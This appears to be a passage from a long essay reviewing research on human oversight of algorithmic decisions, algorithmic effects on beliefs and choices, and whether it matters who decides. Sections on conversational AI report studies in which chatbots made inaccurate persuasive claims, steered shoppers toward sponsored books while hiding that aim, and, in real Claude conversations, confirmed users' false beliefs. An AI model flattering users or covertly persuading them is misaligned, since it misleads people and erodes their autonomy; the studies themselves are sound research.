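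Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to catch because it is a pattern across many cases. A bank employee who sees the software reject one woman cannot tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same income, but an auditor can find this out by comparing a thousand decisions.

### People with a score and the score alone

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, compared people alone, people with a risk score, and the score alone. They recruited 554 members of the public online, each of whom read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. A random group also saw the estimate of an algorithm that used five facts from the profile, such as age and previous convictions. For each estimate the participant earned

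reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who put the risk at 30% for a defendant who caused no trouble would earn 0.91. The last column below counts a prediction above a cut-off of 50% as marking someone as a likely offender.

| Who predicted | Mean reward per estimate | Harmless defendants marked as likely offenders |
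|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the algorithm's score made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. Only about 24% of those who saw the score were more accurate than the algorithm. Participants were also bad at knowing when to trust themselves. More confident participants did slightly worse, and people's opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

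Reviewers can also add bias to a score that does not use race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than unaided people's predictions, it influenced predictions about Black defendants about 26% more than those about white defendants. Participants also raised the algorithm's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. They seem to have reacted partly to facts the algorithm had already counted, such as previous convictions.

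This experiment tested human review under unfavorable conditions. The participants were not judges, and the only information they had about a defendant that the algorithm lacked was race and gender. A judge who has heard from the defendant and her lawyer might have useful information to add.

How people receive the advice matters too. In a second experiment, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several arrangements on 1,156 people who predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 who predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. They measured how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm each arrangement closed:

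gain = (score with help − score without help) / (algorithm's score − score without help)

Showing people the algorithm's estimate closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for loans. Asking them to make their own prediction before seeing the estimate, and then letting them revise it, closed 60% and 82%. This seems to have partly trained them, since even their first predictions were better than those of participants who never saw the algorithm's estimates.

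Telling people the true outcome after each case worked worst, closing 1% of the gap for defendants and 33% for loans. A defendant either offends or does not, and after seeing the first result many participants began to predict 0% or 100%. No arrangement did as well as the algorithm alone.

Better predictions may not lead to better decisions either. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment on government decisions, in which seeing risk scores made people more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The scores drew their attention to risk and away from the purpose of the aid.

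Research on other tasks has found similar results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining people and AI improved results where people had been more accurate than the AI, and worsened them where the AI had been more accurate. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it is now likely to be more accurate than people in more tasks, which makes average reviewers more likely to worsen its decisions.

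### A bail trial in Wisconsin

Online participants have little at stake, so trials with officials at work are better evidence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which a judicial officer would see the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool that tended to recommend cash bail too often. The tool recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

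The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than six percentage points. It did not significantly change the error rate. An error here means setting bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crime on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime.

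The trial had no group of cases that the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how it would have done. Where the judge and the recommendation agreed, replacing the judge would have changed nothing. Where the judge chose a signature bond and the tool recommended bail, the records show how the person behaved. That information is missing only for people for whom the judge set bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, about 9% of the cases in which the judge worked without the tool. The best and worst possible results for the tool come from assuming that all of these people would have behaved well or that none would. The random assignment narrows this range, because the judge released some similar people in the other group of cases.

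Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have set substantially more needless bail than the judge. For new violent crime, it would also have made more errors in total. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. In this trial, the judge with the tool did about as well as the judge alone, and both probably did better than the tool alone.

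Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same facts that the tool uses, and it too recommended bail needlessly often. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so this result is weak evidence about what a current model would recommend.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool shifted some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

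Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seems to have had little effect. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people, and that the decision would make no difference to whether the other 95% offended. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few offences, and the trial is little guide to how advice would affect decisions with larger effects.

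### A child-protection trial in Colorado

For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial in a Colorado county where small teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams can investigate only about 30% of reports. For a random half of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

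Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of about three per 100 children from a base of 17. A result at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068), so the evidence is suggestive. An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit, such as those related to drugs, also fell (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial but not how to combine them, which weakens this evidence somewhat. They found no significant change in how often people reported the children again or authorities removed them from home.

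The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards. The teams did not investigate more families or favour children with high scores. Notes from their meetings mention custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. One explanation is that the score summarised a long file, which left the team more time to consider what the caller had just reported.

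The benefit came mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". The score may also have made treatment fairer. Without it, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so this finding needs a larger test.

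Colorado's results show that an algorithm's advice can help people decide. They are weaker evidence that people improve an algorithm's decisions, because the algorithm made no decisions in the trial. For instance, state law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low.

Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favored the rule by assuming that if it skipped children whom workers had investigated, those children would have been no worse off. Children still came to slightly more harm under the rule than with workers who had the score, at least under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income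 children than the workers did, with no sign that these children would have benefited more.

### Who overrides well

Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

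A court could use such results to decide whose overrides to allow, though it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck. Suppose 12 of a judge's 20 overrides were right. A judge who overrode at random and was right half the time would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

It can also be hard to say whether an override was a mistake. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the economists found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, who reoffend often. Someone who cares only about preventing crime would call this an error. A judge may reply that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who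 did the same thing, and that the score was not meant to measure blame.

Judges also tend to follow advice less as time passes. Green and Chen report that Kentucky made judges consider a risk tool that recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants whom judges released without payment rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions.

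Evidence from recruiting is more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there can look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching a CV database themselves, or skip the list. The study compared how often the process selected equally qualified women and men. The AI's lists were the least balanced, recruiters working alone did better, and recruiters who looked at the AI's list before searching did best.

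But the recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. If they used it more for jobs where women and men apply in similar numbers, the combination would look fairer than it is. The study measured fairness between women and men but not accuracy, because Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. Kaya works for the company, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

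### Why the results differ

The studies differ in many ways, so no single explanation is certain, but the most important factor is probably what the reviewer knows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and past convictions. They write a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), where *U* is useful information that the algorithm lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. Review helps if the reviewer gains more from *U* than she loses through ε and through combining the facts in *X* less well than the algorithm does.

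Green and Chen's online participants had almost no *U*, while Colorado's social workers had a great deal because the algorithm could not use the new allegation. The social workers knew this, so they could see where their own judgment was most needed. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data is not always better if people make the final decision. That may be right for a team that has to discuss a long file in a short meeting, but it seems a poor reason to withhold data from an algorithm that could use it to find more children in danger.

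A fraud reviewer's position is closer to that of the online participants. Nadia has little to add if she sees only the map and the trip record that the software has already processed, but if she can phone the driver, she may learn that he was taking a sick passenger to hospital. The call takes five minutes, so having more information is hard to separate from having more time. In Colorado a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, while Nadia has 96 seconds per flag.

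In Colorado, it may also have helped that the team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, much like the participants who did best in the second online experiment. Nadia's employer could easily do something similar by hiding the fraud score until she has recorded her own view.

Group discussion is another possible reason. Each Colorado team had about five members and had to decide unanimously, so a colleague might have corrected a worker who misread the score. But larger teams did not reduce harm significantly more than smaller ones, and no team in the trial had only one member, so the effect of discussion is still mostly a guess.

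Another difference is that the tool in Wisconsin recommended an action, while the one in Colorado gave only a score and left the team to decide what to do. An article from the Minneapolis Fed on bail in Kentucky points out that a recommendation may change what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, as well as what she believes. For instance, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation may expect more blame if the release goes wrong. A score alone may leave her freer to use what she knows.

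Good advice can also make people careless. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by the researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI tended to "fall asleep at the wheel", and experienced recruiters did better with a less accurate system. The EDPS recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert, which might reduce this problem. Feedback could also help, but the online experiments suggest it should cover many cases at once. Learning that drivers like this one turn out to be honest 30% of the time is more useful to Nadia than learning that the last driver was a fraudster.

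### A trial that could settle it

None of these field studies randomly assigned real cases to a person alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. Such a trial would be fairly easy for fraud flags. The company could draw a random sample of trips, including some that the software had not flagged. Reviewers who see only flagged trips already know how the software classified them, and they cannot find the frauds it missed. The company would then randomly divide the trips among three groups of reviewers: one that never sees whether the software flagged a trip, one that sees this from the start, and one that sees it after recording a first judgment.

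A separate team would investigate every trip thoroughly, without knowing which group had reviewed it or what anyone had decided. All accounts would stay open until this team had finished, so no honest driver would lose income. The team would learn the truth about every trip, whatever the verdict, which would avoid the problem of selective labels. Each group's verdicts could also be compared with the software's own verdicts on the same trips, which represent an algorithm acting alone.

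If the software were wrong about 5% of the trips, the company would need about 1,500 trips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. At ten minutes per trip, the separate team would need 750 hours to investigate all 4,500, which is a modest amount of work for a company that suspends thousands of drivers. The trial should run over several months, since reviewers may look less carefully once they are used to software that is usually right.

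If most of the reviewers' overrides turned out to be wrong, the company would do better to have Nadia look for faulty rules across many cases. If most were right, it would have reason to keep her reviewing individual flags and give her more time for each.

Bail and child protection decisions are harder to test because they affect what happens next. Nobody can learn how a child would have fared after a visit that never took place. A trial would therefore have to let an algorithm make some of the decisions. It could leave out cases where the law requires a particular decision, and choose randomly between the person's decision and the algorithm's only when they differ. In Wisconsin, they differed in about 30% of the cases where the judge worked without the tool, so about 300 of every 1,000 such cases would be decided at random.

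Many people would object to letting a lottery decide whether a defendant must pay bail. Supporters can answer that in cities like New York, chance already largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge. A lottery would be harder to defend in child protection, where its result could leave a child in danger.

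## How far algorithms change beliefs and choices

In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing a recommendation had only a small effect on the judge's decisions. Feeds, chatbots and default settings may also have little effect on people's decisions about their own lives. If so, choice engines will do little good and hypernudges will do little harm. The cases for guidance and for personal control therefore both depend on how large these effects are.

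People often fail to distinguish four effects of algorithms. If Lena's video app stops showing her reports on her town council, that changes what she sees. If she then comes to think the council does nothing, it also changes what she believes, and if she therefore stays home on election day, it changes what she chooses. After two years she may no longer care who runs the town, which is a change in what she wants.

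Lena's freedom of choice depends mostly on what she sees, since she can't go to a meeting she never hears about. Her autonomy depends more on what she believes and wants. Her choices can change without reducing either. If a true report persuades her to vote for someone else, she has lost no option and is still acting on her own reasons.

### Feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested whether ranking changes political attitudes. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.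 The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, reports on its podcast page *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that reducing reshared posts, or posts from like-minded people, did not change attitudes either.

Later experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American users install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving hostile political posts down some users' feeds and adding more of them to others'. A language model counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices.

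In a 2025 study in *Science*, X users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a control group, and users who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. The true effects could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of the platform. Co-author Chenyan Jia stressed to Northeastern University that the team had not removed anything. Participants therefore kept nearly all their freedom of choice, but a change most of them did not notice affected how they felt about other people.

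Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some had to switch, and the effect depended on the direction:

| Change in percentage points | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
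|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every figure in the last column could easily be due to chance. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

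The last row suggests why switching the ranking off did so little. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists and less than half as many by news organisations. Some users followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where people had used ranked feeds for years before researchers switched them to chronological ones. But users who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently, perhaps because they care more about control. The "on" results also come from only 1,206 people on one platform, in a period when its owner could change the algorithm without telling anyone.

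### Conversations with AI

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

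The most effective instruction was to give people many facts. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, while instructions to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values had less effect. Additional training for persuasion also helped, especially for smaller models. Tailoring the conversation to the person added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results offer some reassurance to people who fear that a company could use its profile of Lena to change her opinions.

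Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate overall. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

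*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot changed voters' preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so its effect might be different in a real campaign.

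Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

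Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points from one conversation is small, but it may matter more for someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

Whether such persuasion reduces autonomy depends largely on whether the facts are true and relevant. A voter who changes her mind because of good evidence is using her own reason. But participants were very bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Participants therefore depended on whoever had built and instructed the system to make it accurate.

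### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was effective at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment.

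Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. It is hard to say these people lost autonomy, since the AI got them to act on a view they already held. A campaign could still gain a lot by mobilising only its own supporters.

The clearest evidence that algorithms change choices comes from shopping. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

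| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First among a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with warnings and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its aim | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. This is close to a real version of the test for the sofa offer, which was whether the offer would still work if the app explained what it was doing. Most of the chatbot's influence remained after disclosure, so it did not need secrecy to be effective. The version that hid its aim comes closest to manipulation. It was less persuasive, but fewer than 15% of the shoppers who used it noticed any bias.

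The stakes were low. In every group, more than 60% of participants gave up their book for a dollar, so many probably did not care much which one they picked. These results do not show that a chatbot could triple the share of people who choose a particular mortgage. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship.

### The dispute over nudges

Nudges have a much longer research record than chatbots, but it is less reliable than it once seemed. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) puts the total at over 200 studies and 440 measured effects. The average effect was *d* = 0.43, where

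*d* = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

With an effect of that size, the average person who gets a nudge would do better than about 67% of people who do not.

That average depends on which studies get published. Suppose a nudge does nothing and 200 teams test it. About five will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only those five publish, a meta-analysis will show a clear effect.

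Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate how many weak or negative results are missing. They found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also found signs that low results were missing, and concluded that nudges work in some cases but not generally. In a third reply, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion given in its title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

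A few nudges can have strong effects even when the average effect is close to zero, if many others are useless. Automatic enrolment in a pension is probably one of the strong ones, because workers who do nothing end up saving, whereas a reminder on a poster works only if people act on it. Defenders of guidance should therefore cite evidence for the particular nudge they propose.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people respond more to a nudge towards something they already want, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference to their response. If so, a nudge could help someone who already wants a pension to start one, but it would be a poor way to make someone want one. Companies would also have little excuse for keeping their nudges secret.

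Personalising nudges can help, at least when software chooses whom to nudge. In a field experiment with more than 53,000 American college students, Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess tested reminders to renew financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised the share who applied early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The researchers estimate that reminding only a well-chosen half would have kept about 75% of this benefit, making each reminder about 50% more effective on average. Targeting the students least likely to apply worked badly. The experiment did not test software that keeps adjusting the nudge itself, which is what worried Yeung about hypernudges.

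### Answers in place of links

Search engines now often put an AI summary above their links. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Summaries tend to appear for certain kinds of question, so they may not explain the whole gap.

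An earlier set of experiments, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw an answer box above the search results. Those who saw one spent less time searching and clicked on fewer results. In another experiment, 1,138 American voters asked a simulated voice assistant about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. A single biased answer shifted their voting preferences by more than 40%. The voters knew almost nothing else about the candidates, so the result is weak evidence about elections that people follow closely. It is more relevant to questions about an unfamiliar medicine or a local judge.

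A person who reads only the summary can still open every link, so she has formally lost no freedom of choice. But she sees one account instead of several, which makes it harder for her to notice when that account is wrong.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Experiments show what AI can do when researchers tell it to persuade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. In a test, over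 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The usual pattern was that users looked for confirmation and Claude gave it, for instance by agreeing that strangers were watching them.

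Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no case of a user's values clearly changing. But they could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may see nothing wrong.

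Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. They also gave high ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but low ratings when they regretted what they had done. They could not report harm they hadn't noticed, just as Alice was content with the assistant that had talked her out of eating well. A company that trains an assistant on such ratings may therefore reward it for misleading people.

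These rates are rough. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, other assistants attract different users, and many harms would not be visible in a single conversation. The study also had no comparison group, so some users might have held the same false beliefs without Claude.

### Small effects on many people

At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Small effects can also decide a close election. If one candidate were set to win by 5.05 million votes to 4.95 million, persuading 60,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch sides would reverse the result. That is six in every thousand voters.

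The company in this example would have changed who governs the country without controlling the voters. Controlling someone's choice means being able to bring about whichever choice one wants, fairly reliably, and 994 of every 1,000 voters did what they would have done anyway. The company would not have reliably controlled elections either. It could not have reversed a ten-point lead, and a rival using a similar system might have cancelled out its effort. It would also have had to get people to listen. In the contest with the debaters, where half the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes, researchers had paid people to take part.

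The danger is greater when a company has no rivals. A platform chooses the ranking for all its users, and a company that builds the most persuasive AI can decide which positions that AI argues for. This strengthens the case for collective control.

Averages can also hide strong effects on a few people. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in twenty moved by forty and the rest did not move. The second case would be a much more serious threat to the autonomy of the people who moved.

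### Trials that last for years

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, but what people want may take years to change. A better trial would begin when people join a platform, before its ranking has influenced whom they follow. Because people influence their friends, the platform should randomly assign many whole towns to either a ranked or a chronological feed, keep consenting new users in each town on that feed for two years, and then compare the towns. Independent researchers would need records of what each person saw and notice of every change to the algorithm.

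The trial would have to be large. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, researchers need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With 600 in each group, roughly the number used for the "on" results from X, they could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would require even more people, since neighbours tend to resemble one another.

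Changes in what people want are the hardest to judge. Researchers could ask new users what they hope to get from the platform and what they would not want to become. Two years later, they could show the same users how the feed had changed what they saw and ask whether they accept the result. Researchers would need both answers because of cases like Alice's. If many people had become what they had hoped to avoid, or rejected the change once they understood it, that would be strong evidence for turning profiling off by default. If most had moved towards their original aims and still approved, the case for guidance would be stronger.

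Companies that run AI assistants could do something similar. They could randomly give consenting users either an ordinary assistant or one that asks for their reasons before advising them, then ask six months later which decisions they stand by. This would reveal some regrets that people otherwise never report.

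## Whether it matters who decides

Someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may regret only the outcome. It is harder to say what she loses when software makes the same decision a person would have made.

Suppose a bank has two loan offices. A clerk decides in one and an algorithm decides in the other. If the same 1,000 people applied to both, each office would approve the same 700 and refuse the same 300. Omar, who wants €8,000 for a van, is one of the 300. The offices are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who thinks a person should decide has to explain what Omar would get from the clerk that he doesn't get from the algorithm.

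To find out whether the decider matters in itself, we have to assume that the offices would agree about every possible applicant, not only this year's. If they agree only about this year's, the clerk may still cope better with an odd case next year, such as a nurse whose hospital paid her late. That is a good reason to want a clerk, but it concerns the accuracy of the decisions rather than who makes them.

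### Changing one thing at a time

At first, both offices send a letter that says only "refused". The clerk only looks up each applicant's score in a table, so Omar seems to gain nothing from her involvement. She may need a loan herself one day, but she doesn't draw on that when she reads a number off a table.

In the next version of the case, the algorithm's office gives **reasons**. It tells Omar that his debt payments take up 45% of his income and that the limit is 40%. He earns €2,400 a month, so he would have to cut his payments from €1,080 to €960 to meet the limit. The clerk's letter still says only "refused". Most people in Omar's position would now prefer the algorithm. Reasons clearly matter, but a person doesn't have to write them, as long as they are the real reasons for the decision.

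Suppose Omar also gets **a chance to object**, and he replies that one of the debts belongs to his brother. The hearing is a sham unless his reply can change the decision, though a real hearing could go a year without any objection succeeding. Software that can read his reply and check the records could meet that condition. Some people will feel that nobody has really heard Omar unless someone cares whether he is right. People may well hope for that from a hearing, but a bored clerk doesn't provide it either.

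The clerk's office has a clearer advantage when Omar wants **someone to blame**. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in his lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1986) that moral blame applies only to those who can reflect critically on their conduct and change it as a result, which a credit-scoring formula cannot do. His account doesn't exclude machines by definition, because this reflection can have prior causes, but a machine would have to be able to judge its own conduct by what it could justify to others. The bank could remove part of the clerk's advantage by naming a manager who answers for the algorithm. Omar could then blame her for a careless rule, though not for misjudging him, since she never considered his case. The clerk can also wrong him in a way that the formula cannot, for instance by despising him while she follows the rules.

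Finally, the bank could give Omar **a part in the decision** by letting him choose which office considers his application. He has no claim to decide the result, because the bank is lending its own money. If he picks the algorithm, knowing how both offices work, he has less to complain about afterwards.

### Why choice has value

Scanlon describes three kinds of reason for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. The most obvious is that choosing gets better results. In a restaurant, he is more likely to enjoy his dinner if he orders it himself. But at an exotic restaurant where he doesn't know the food well, he might eat better if a knowledgeable friend ordered for him.

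Choosing can also express something about the person who chooses. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick one she liked better, because his choice shows what he knows and feels about her. The third kind of reason is symbolic. Where people normally decide for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to seems less competent than people are expected to be. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner after all, to avoid showing everyone how little he knows about food. He doesn't claim that these are the only reasons.

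When people delegate decisions about their own lives, they can lose value of all three kinds. Ana, the saver with the credit card debt, would probably lose little by letting good software choose her pension fund, because she may get a better fund and few people express themselves through a fund. If the software chose a birthday present for her mother, her mother might like the present more, but it would mean less because Ana hadn't chosen it, however accurate the software was.

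Scanlon uses the same distinctions to explain when paternalism seems justified. Choosing badly must risk a serious loss, and the circumstances must make it hard to choose well. People must also lose little self-expression, and many people must be prone to the mistake, so that the rule does not treat one group as inferior. Choice engines may not meet this last condition. An employer that enrols everyone in a pension treats all its workers as equally likely to forget. An engine that makes opting out harder only for workers it rates as bad with money may help those workers more, but it also singles them out.

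Omar's case is different because the decision was never his, so automating it doesn't take away a way for him to get what he wants or express himself. His remaining objection is mostly symbolic, and it depends on how the bank treats other people. If customers with more than €100,000 in savings see a clerk and everyone else gets the algorithm, the bank is signaling that Omar ranks below them. It could remove that insult by sending everyone to the clerk or everyone to the algorithm, so the objection is more to unequal treatment than to software.

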